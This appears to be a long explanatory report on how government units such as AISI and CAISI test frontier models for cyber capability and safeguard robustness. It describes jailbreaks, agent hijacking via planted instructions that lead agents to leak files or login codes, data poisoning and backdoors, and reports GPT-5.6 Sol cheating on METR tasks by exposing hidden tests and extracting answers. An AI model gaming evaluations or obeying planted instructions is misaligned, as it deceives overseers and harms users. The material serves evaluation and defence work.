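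AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. The reported times imply that the 12 runs took more than 160 hours in total. Four days contain only 96 hours, so AISI must have run copies of the range in parallel. The ability to do this is a practical advantage of a simulated network. After spending five months building the range, AISI could get a dozen results on a new model in less than a week.

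The results cover models from a single company. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other developers' frontier models too. Until it does, the range can't be used to rank companies.

### What the setup error changes

The misconfigured router, which gave the models access to protected internal services, was a flaw in the experiment that AISI's own checks had missed. The models still had no login credentials, but they started from what AISI, quoted by Mathur, calls "a position of assumed compromise". Security testers use this term for an exercise that begins with the attacker already partly inside. They often choose to begin there because they expect that someone in any large organisation will eventually open a malicious attachment or lose a laptop.

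Because of the error, the models never had to get past the outer machines, so AISI can't claim that they would have broken into this network from outside, or estimate from these runs how often they would have succeeded. The median times and costs also cover only part of the intended attack, and a complete one would presumably take longer.

The error also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the design. The NCSC reviewed a plan in which the router protected the internal services, but the router did not protect them in the network the models attacked. If the models' routes depended on this mistake, the reviewed design could still be sound. The experiment showed that the network was vulnerable as AISI had built it, which is useful to know because real companies also make mistakes that their reviewers miss. It is a weaker finding than showing that the models could defeat the design itself.

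The error casts much less doubt on the finding about what the models did once inside. They started with no credentials and, without being told how, obtained an administrator's credential for research systems that the designers had separated from the rest. They did this in all 23 completed runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also survives the error if all three models faced the same version of the range, because the older model would then have had the same unintended advantage and still failed. If anything, its failure is more informative than a failure from the planned starting position, because the model had less of the attack left to complete.

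Some of the network's other settings also favoured the attacker. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well with the software that simulated the machines. The systems also lacked the most recent security updates, as their baseline dated from before September 2026. Nobody has published a measurement of how much difference these settings made. The lack of internet access presumably made attacks harder, because the models could not look anything up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC thinks the network may still be more secure than many real ones despite these weaknesses.

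AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly in the next version and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That should let it measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to move around afterwards. Starting outside may also bring back the uncertainty about whether a route exists. The Astra models proved that Zero Energy has a route from the inside, but nobody has yet shown that it has one from the outside. If the next models fail from the outside, AISI will have to work out whether they lacked the skill or no route existed.

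### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI tracks progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first found that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models in the data, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, and it thinks the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

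Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.3 if it doubles every five months. A bank that planned its defences around the older estimate of eight months would expect models in two years to handle tasks eight times as long as today's. At the newer rate, they would handle tasks about 28 times as long.

The falling estimates might mean that progress sped up, that AISI underestimated it earlier because its estimate was based on few models, or both. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI says that the models of 2026 advanced faster than it forecast, even though it raised its forecasts throughout the year. Since its forecasts have repeatedly been too low, it is reasonable to suspect that the next one will be too.

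The prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy fits this pattern imperfectly, because AISI presumably made it about the range as designed, and the models solved a version with an unintended head start. The planned version might have gone unsolved until the new year. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, did not offer this as an excuse when he told The Guardian, in a remark quoted by Engadget, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Given how consistently both Astra models succeeded, he was probably right to treat the forecast as wrong.

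AISI also estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who cites AISI's estimate of four to six months and concludes that open models will probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Since Astra was released in September 2026, that lag would put the date between January and March 2027. The estimate matters to defenders because anyone can remove from an open-weight model the kind of safeguards that AISI had OpenAI disable for the test.

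Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attackers are already using AI more. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. This is weaker evidence about capability than a controlled test, since victims may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks or more willing to report them.

### How quickly a test stops being useful

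A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish between them. AISI's expert puzzles moved much closer to saturation in about a year. As of April 2025, no model could complete any of them, according to Basckeira in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, and by the following spring two models were solving around 70%.

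The Last Ones was informative for a shorter time. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. In September, five months after the first success, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved the considerably harder Zero Energy in every completed run. A pass-or-fail test is most useful when models pass it only some of the time, because testers can then see improvement as it happens. AISI never observed a model at that stage on Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, always failed it.

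AISI's doubling estimates help explain why this keeps happening. If models can now complete tasks of length L, and this length doubles every T months, they will reach a task of length D after T × log₂(D/L) months. Suppose designers aim at tasks four times as long as today's models can manage, which is two doublings away. Models would reach those tasks in 16 months if each doubling takes eight months, and in ten months if it takes five. If the test takes five months to build, it would be useful for 11 months in the first case and only five in the second.

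Each doubling of a test's difficulty extends its useful life by only one doubling time. To get a full year of use after a five-month build, designers would have to aim at tasks about four times beyond current models at the older rate and more than ten times beyond them at the newer one. At first, every model would fail a test that hard, and testers would learn nothing else from it. The formula is only a rough guide, because length is one of several kinds of difficulty and nobody knows in advance how long a route through an unplanted network will be. But it suggests that a unit needs several ranges of graded difficulty, and that it should already be building the next one when it puts the current one into use.

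When every new model passes a test, testers can also compare the models' run times and costs. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but their median run times and costs differed clearly. However, OpenAI sets its prices for commercial reasons, and a model may finish sooner because it runs on faster computers. Counting tokens avoids both problems, though not all developers divide text into tokens in the same way.

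Another option is to rebuild an old test from new material. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a test that uses software vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original but 39% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures. The older vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data, in which case the 100% overstated its skill, or the newer ones may be more difficult. In either case, the new version can again distinguish better models from worse ones, but its designers will have to keep replacing the material because the vulnerabilities will turn up in the training data of later models.

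The classified benchmark that US agencies are building under the June 2026 order should be less exposed to this, since developers can't train on questions they never see. But secrecy doesn't slow the general growth in capability. If the director of the NSA sets a fixed threshold on that benchmark and models keep improving at the rate AISI estimates, every new frontier model may soon exceed it, and the agencies will need harder questions to tell which models are more dangerous.

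## Testing whether the model itself can be attacked or misused

Zero Energy tested whether a model can attack other people's computers. Cybersecurity risk also includes weaknesses in the model itself. An outsider may turn it against the person using it, or a user may persuade it to ignore its safeguards. A model that is bad at hacking can still be easy to turn against its user, so a low score on a cyber range doesn't rule out these weaknesses. NIST lists offensive skills under CAISI's Cyber team, and agent hijacking, data poisoning and jailbreaking under CAISI's Agent Security team.

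In **agent hijacking**, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. For example, an agent asked to summarise a manager's email might also send her files to a stranger. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) explains that agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside material as one combined input. Hijacking can happen because this leaves no firm boundary between instructions and data.

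In **data poisoning**, someone tampers with the material a model learns from to give it a flaw, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. In October 2025, AISI reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

In **jailbreaking**, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The people at risk are usually third parties, such as the targets of a cyberattack that the model helps plan.

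### How a safeguard test works

A safeguard test starts with a list of requests that the model should refuse. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber queries, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This avoids disputes over whether a request breaks the company's rules, but it gives the developer some control over the questions. CAISI wrote its own list of 30 cyber requests, described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each has a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security professionals have good reasons to ask for much of the same help.

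Expert testers then try to get answers, usually within a time limit. They may write their attacks by hand or automate much of the work with software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team asked a model how to make a lethal mixture at home. The model declined, but it gave a detailed recipe after the team's software had sent it thousands of questions and prompts.

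Testers can score the test by the share of requests the model refuses. This is easy to repeat and lets them compare models against the same attacks, but a high refusal rate can offer less protection than it suggests. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 25 times has a 93% chance of getting at least one answer.

AISI often reports expert hours instead, meaning the time a specialist needed to break the safeguards. This is closer to the effort an attacker would need, though it depends on the skill and luck of a few people. AISI times the search for a **universal jailbreak**, one that works across a range of malicious requests. To count, the jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

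How often a model answers harmful requests doesn't measure how much harm it could do, because the answers may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. CAISI therefore also checks how much relevant detail a response contains. When it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, it found that the most effective public jailbreak tended to make answers to cyber requests less detailed.

### What AISI found, and what developers changed

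AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had provided, including when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. The Star reported in May 2026, probably about the same test, that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the safeguards in the released product worked.

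The expert time needed to break a model's safeguards can also fall quickly once someone automates the work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers cannot assume that safeguards that withstood hours of manual attacks would last as long against this technique.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of tests. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one.

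This comparison is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't reliably show what attackers would need. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours included developing a new attack. If the new attack became public and the developer did not block it, the next person might need only minutes to use it. AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

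Progress was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of AISI's red team, described one model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Companies sometimes build a monitor for one kind of danger that does nothing about the rest, so a claim that a model "resists jailbreaks for hours" may be true only of the category its developer defended best.

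AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its robustness to attack. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences.

OpenAI's changes since then fit this explanation. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and it covered more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found. For GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on training the model itself to refuse. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6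 Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also retests new models against old jailbreaks so that fixes carry over to the next version.

OpenAI produced these figures using its own set of attacks, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from government testing. They also compare the model only with its predecessor. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that such comparisons can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure by a common standard or how it compares with competitors' models. A government unit that tests several companies' models is well placed to supply such a standard.

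### Testing for agent hijacking

In a hijacking test, evaluators give the agent an ordinary job and hide a hostile instruction in the material it needs. The agent fails if it carries out that instruction. In an early experiment, published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of such scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich. The scenarios simulate an office, a bank, a travel service and a messaging system. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

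The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then designed attacks for this particular model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to test them. Their best attack worked 81% of the time against the same model, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments. Anyone who had tested only the existing attacks would have wrongly concluded that the agent was fairly safe.

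CAISI also found that repeated attempts made attacks more successful. Across five hostile tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The 80% rate therefore means that the agent resisted some tasks much more consistently than others. An average can hide the most important result, because running a malicious program is much more serious than sending a harmless email to the wrong person.

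In a later competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers with little time may therefore do best to start with attacks that have worked on a robust model.

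### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's most prominent public comparisons are between Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The evaluation compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks covering capability, cost, security and censorship.

The DeepSeek models were much less secure than the American frontier models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions as agents built on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In one hijacking test, a DeepSeek agent tried to send away its user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for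 the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

CAISI reported no hijacking or jailbreak tests in its next two evaluations of Chinese models. The December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship, and the May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

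CAISI tested security again in July 2026, this time on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It judged the model about level with GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and chose the best for each situation, but none hijacked the model. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks had more success. GLM-5.2 withstood that system for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

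GLM-5.2's safeguards also depended heavily on whether a task looked malicious. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws and weren't framed as overtly malicious. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look much better than they were. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

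Later in July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a cyber range, and finished the whole range in one of ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

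In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. NIST later called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

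### Are the comparisons fair?

The most serious technical objection is that CAISI compared models in different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but tested the closed American models through cloud services, where companies can add filters around the model. CAISI acknowledges in the GLM-5.2 assessment that tests of Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards. Some of the gap between the Chinese and American models may therefore come from these filters rather than from the models themselves.

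The reply is that many businesses would run an open-weight model this way, so for them the bare model is the product. This seems right, but it means that CAISI's figures are useful mainly to a company that hosts the model itself, and much less so for judging DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own app. In the 2025 group, the fairest comparison for DeepSeek is with gpt-oss, an American model that is also open-weight.

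In its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI measured capability with the closed American models' system-level safeguards turned off. It turned them back on for the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 evaluation. A reader who combines the two sets of results may wrongly conclude that an American product has both the full hacking ability and the full protection.

Critics can also question the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and that they include private tests whose questions should not have leaked into training data. Committing in advance rules out picking the tests on which DeepSeek did worst, but the selection still isn't neutral, because someone had to decide which abilities to include and how much weight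 to give each. AISI, looking only at cyber ability, found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The CAISI and AISI estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different skills, but the eight-month figure can't be applied to Chinese AI in general.

CAISI's position in government also raises a political objection. The president's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" that proved American dominance. An agency with that assignment has a motive to find faults. But CAISI has since published some results favorable to Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 fairly hard to hijack. It also reproduced some of both developers' own scores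 to check that it had set the models up properly. Its measurements look more trustworthy than the press release about the 2025 results. Selective publication may be a bigger source of bias, since CAISI kept publishing on Chinese models after the administration halted its publications in June.

For open-weight models, all these safeguard results describe the best case. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026). On two standard tests, the modified model refused only 2% or 3% of harmful requests and lost little of its ability. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent replication would be welcome. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is a more promising defence. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models,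 though further training might undo it.

### What it means to find nothing

A successful jailbreak proves that the tested version had a weakness and sets an upper limit on the effort an attack requires. If an expert broke a model in seven hours, someone with the same skill and access needs no more time than that. Further testing cannot overturn this result, but it becomes out of date if the developer fixes the weakness.

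Failing to find a successful attack proves much less than finding one. If testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate of such attempts is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the true rate could still be 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times on average. This limit holds only if the attacker uses the same kinds of attack as the testers. Real attackers look for new kinds, and one success is enough if they can reuse it.

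FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how a negative result can be useful. Its software recombined known jailbreaking techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. It found no universal jailbreaks in the two strongest models but tens to hundreds in two other frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. A buyer should care about that difference. But FAR.AI treats passing as a minimum standard because it deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how much testers can miss when they don't adapt their attacks.

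AISI had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so if it fails to break the next one, the most likely explanation is that the testers ran out of time. OpenAI had closed many universal jailbreaks that its own attackers found while working on GPT-5.6, but AI Frontiers reports that someone still found one that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. A unit that finds nothing should therefore state which version it tested, how much time it had, how many people searched, how skilled they were, and what they knew about the safeguards.

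Data poisoning is the hardest attack to test for. A tester looking for a jailbreak can see when the model gives a forbidden answer, but a poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a trigger that only the attacker knows. American officials worry that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that could send out users' information. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. CAISI could confirm the officials' suspicion by finding a backdoor, but it can't rule backdoors out by testing alone because it can't try every possible trigger.

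## Turning test runs into a capability estimate

Most runs end in either success or failure. A testing unit needs statistics to turn a batch of these results into a claim about what a model can do. The claim also depends on how the testers set up the runs and on whether the test is sound.

### What testers choose before a run

Testers have to decide how much computing a model may use on each attempt, usually by setting a token limit, and this choice can greatly change the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the leading models reliably complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about 2 hours. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, on fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million AISI would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

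Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. AISI and Irregular each ran private cyber tasks with unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate on AISI's tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If that pattern continued, repeating the gain from raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would require raising it again to a billion. Still, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. These runs cost about $10 each on average, so ten runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. A government can afford that, although runs on a range like Zero Energy cost far more.

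More computing doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code.

A time limit has the same effect as a token limit. If AISI had stopped GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy after 40 hours, just short of the median time, at least six of its 11 successes would have become failures.

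Testers sometimes choose a low token limit on purpose. For its standard set of narrow cyber tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to estimate how long a task they can handle. This is a reasonable way to compare models over time, but the results are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. A low limit also makes progress look slower. For models of the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI based its estimate that task length doubles in just under five months on the lower limit, so the estimate probably understates the pace of progress.

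The scaffold also affects how well a model performs. For its longest runs, AISI added software that condensed the model's earlier work so the model could keep track of more of it. AISI couldn't work out exactly how much of the success came from the scaffold. Testers therefore need to check that their own scaffold isn't holding a model back. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, checked its scaffold by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on a programming test, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

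Testers also decide which tools and hints to provide. On Zero Energy, AISI supplied Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, but no hints. According to Help Net Security, AISI thought a person steering the agent could have improved the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The scoring rule can change a result even when the model did the same thing. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks and solved 20 of 22 challenges in another set at least once. The model may have failed most of its attempts at some of those 20, so the second figure doesn't mean a success rate of 91%. The method of marking also matters. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents did substantially worse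 when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automated checks.

A capability result is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better scaffold or another ten million tokens might turn a failure into a success. The model might also have deliberately underperformed. But a result can be too high if the model gets credit for remembering the answer or for cheating.

### How much a few runs can establish

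If a model succeeds in x of n runs, its observed success rate is p̂ = x/n. Its true rate, p, is the share of runs it would complete over a very large number of attempts under the same conditions. Testers usually express their uncertainty about p as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

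(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60% for its success rate. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, which gives about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap, which doesn't prove that the rates are equal, but Fisher's exact test also finds little evidence of a difference. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, testers would need almost 100 runs.

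Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about a model's true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. In an exact calculation, the lowest plausible true rate is the value of p at which 12 straight successes would have only a 2.5% chance, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. Solving p^12 = 0.025 gives about 74%. The model could fail as often as about one time in four, though a success rate near 100% fits the results better. By the same method, a model that fails ten times out of ten could have a true success rate as high as 31%.

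An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a true rate of 30% has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But an observed 3 out of 10 is also consistent with a true rate of 11%, the bottom of the interval, which would lower that chance to about 69%. And if defenders would notice the first failed attempt and block the attacker, the single-run rate is the more useful figure.

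These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven. Its average success rate is 30%, but it would fail all ten of ten tries at any of the seven. An interval also can't account for a flaw that every run shares. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy began with the same router error, and 1,000 runs would not have corrected for it.

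When testers average a score over many tasks, they also have to decide whether it describes only those tasks or others like them. NIST guidance published in February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones, as Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. For the wider claim, with m tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average is roughly

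A/m + B/(mk)

where A is the variance in true success rates between tasks and B is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating the same questions reduces only the second term. A unit that wants to claim a model is good at chemistry in general therefore needs more questions, and it needs to have drawn them from the right population. CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks asks evaluators to begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

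### Time horizons

A success rate means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. METR and AISI therefore also estimate a **time horizon**, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR times people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

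P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon, which AISI uses for its cyber tasks, is always shorter, at h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two. Neither figure is the time the model itself spends working.

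The human timings are a weak point in the method, especially for long tasks, because it is expensive to have several experts complete them. AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would not change. Errors in only the longest tasks would be worse, because they would also distort the trend.

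For many uses, a business would want to know the length of task a model completes 99% of the time. METR doesn't report this because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because the estimate would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could score at most 98%.

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. METR estimated it at 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Strong models are harder to measure because the test contains few tasks long enough to challenge them. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated. A few disputed runs on the longest tasks can now change an estimate substantially.

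This happened in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

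| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes produced a horizon far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Counting them as failures is the best way to measure what the model did within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do, since it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating.

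The choice also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another team could get a different estimate from the same model and tasks.

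METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own measurements, which an outside test is supposed to check.

### Memorised answers and broken questions

Faults in the test can also make a score misleading. **Contamination**, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate the score. A broken question usually lowers it, because correct answers are marked wrong.

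SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, had both problems. It contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and its fix must pass automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test limited progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would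 fail. Other tests checked for repairs that the description hadn't asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. If a model working only from the descriptions could solve none of these, its highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The audit may also have missed errors that inflate scores. It looked only at tasks o3 tended to fail, so it would have left out most tests that are lenient enough to accept a bad repair.

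OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. On one task, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the hidden test required but the task description didn't specify. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Broken tasks make contamination more harmful, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that an equally skilled model would otherwise fail.

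OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found that 27.4% of the 731 public tasks were broken, while human engineers found that 34.1% were. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share OpenAI considered sound, so they must have passed some broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, but the engineers named leniency as the main fault in only 9.4% of the set. The auditors may have been too harsh on some tasks, or the models may have got the answers elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according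 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But it published evidence of contamination in its own model, and anyone who doubts the audits can read the public tasks.

### What secret tests fix, and what they hide

Keeping new questions secret protects a test from contamination. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform for this purpose, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

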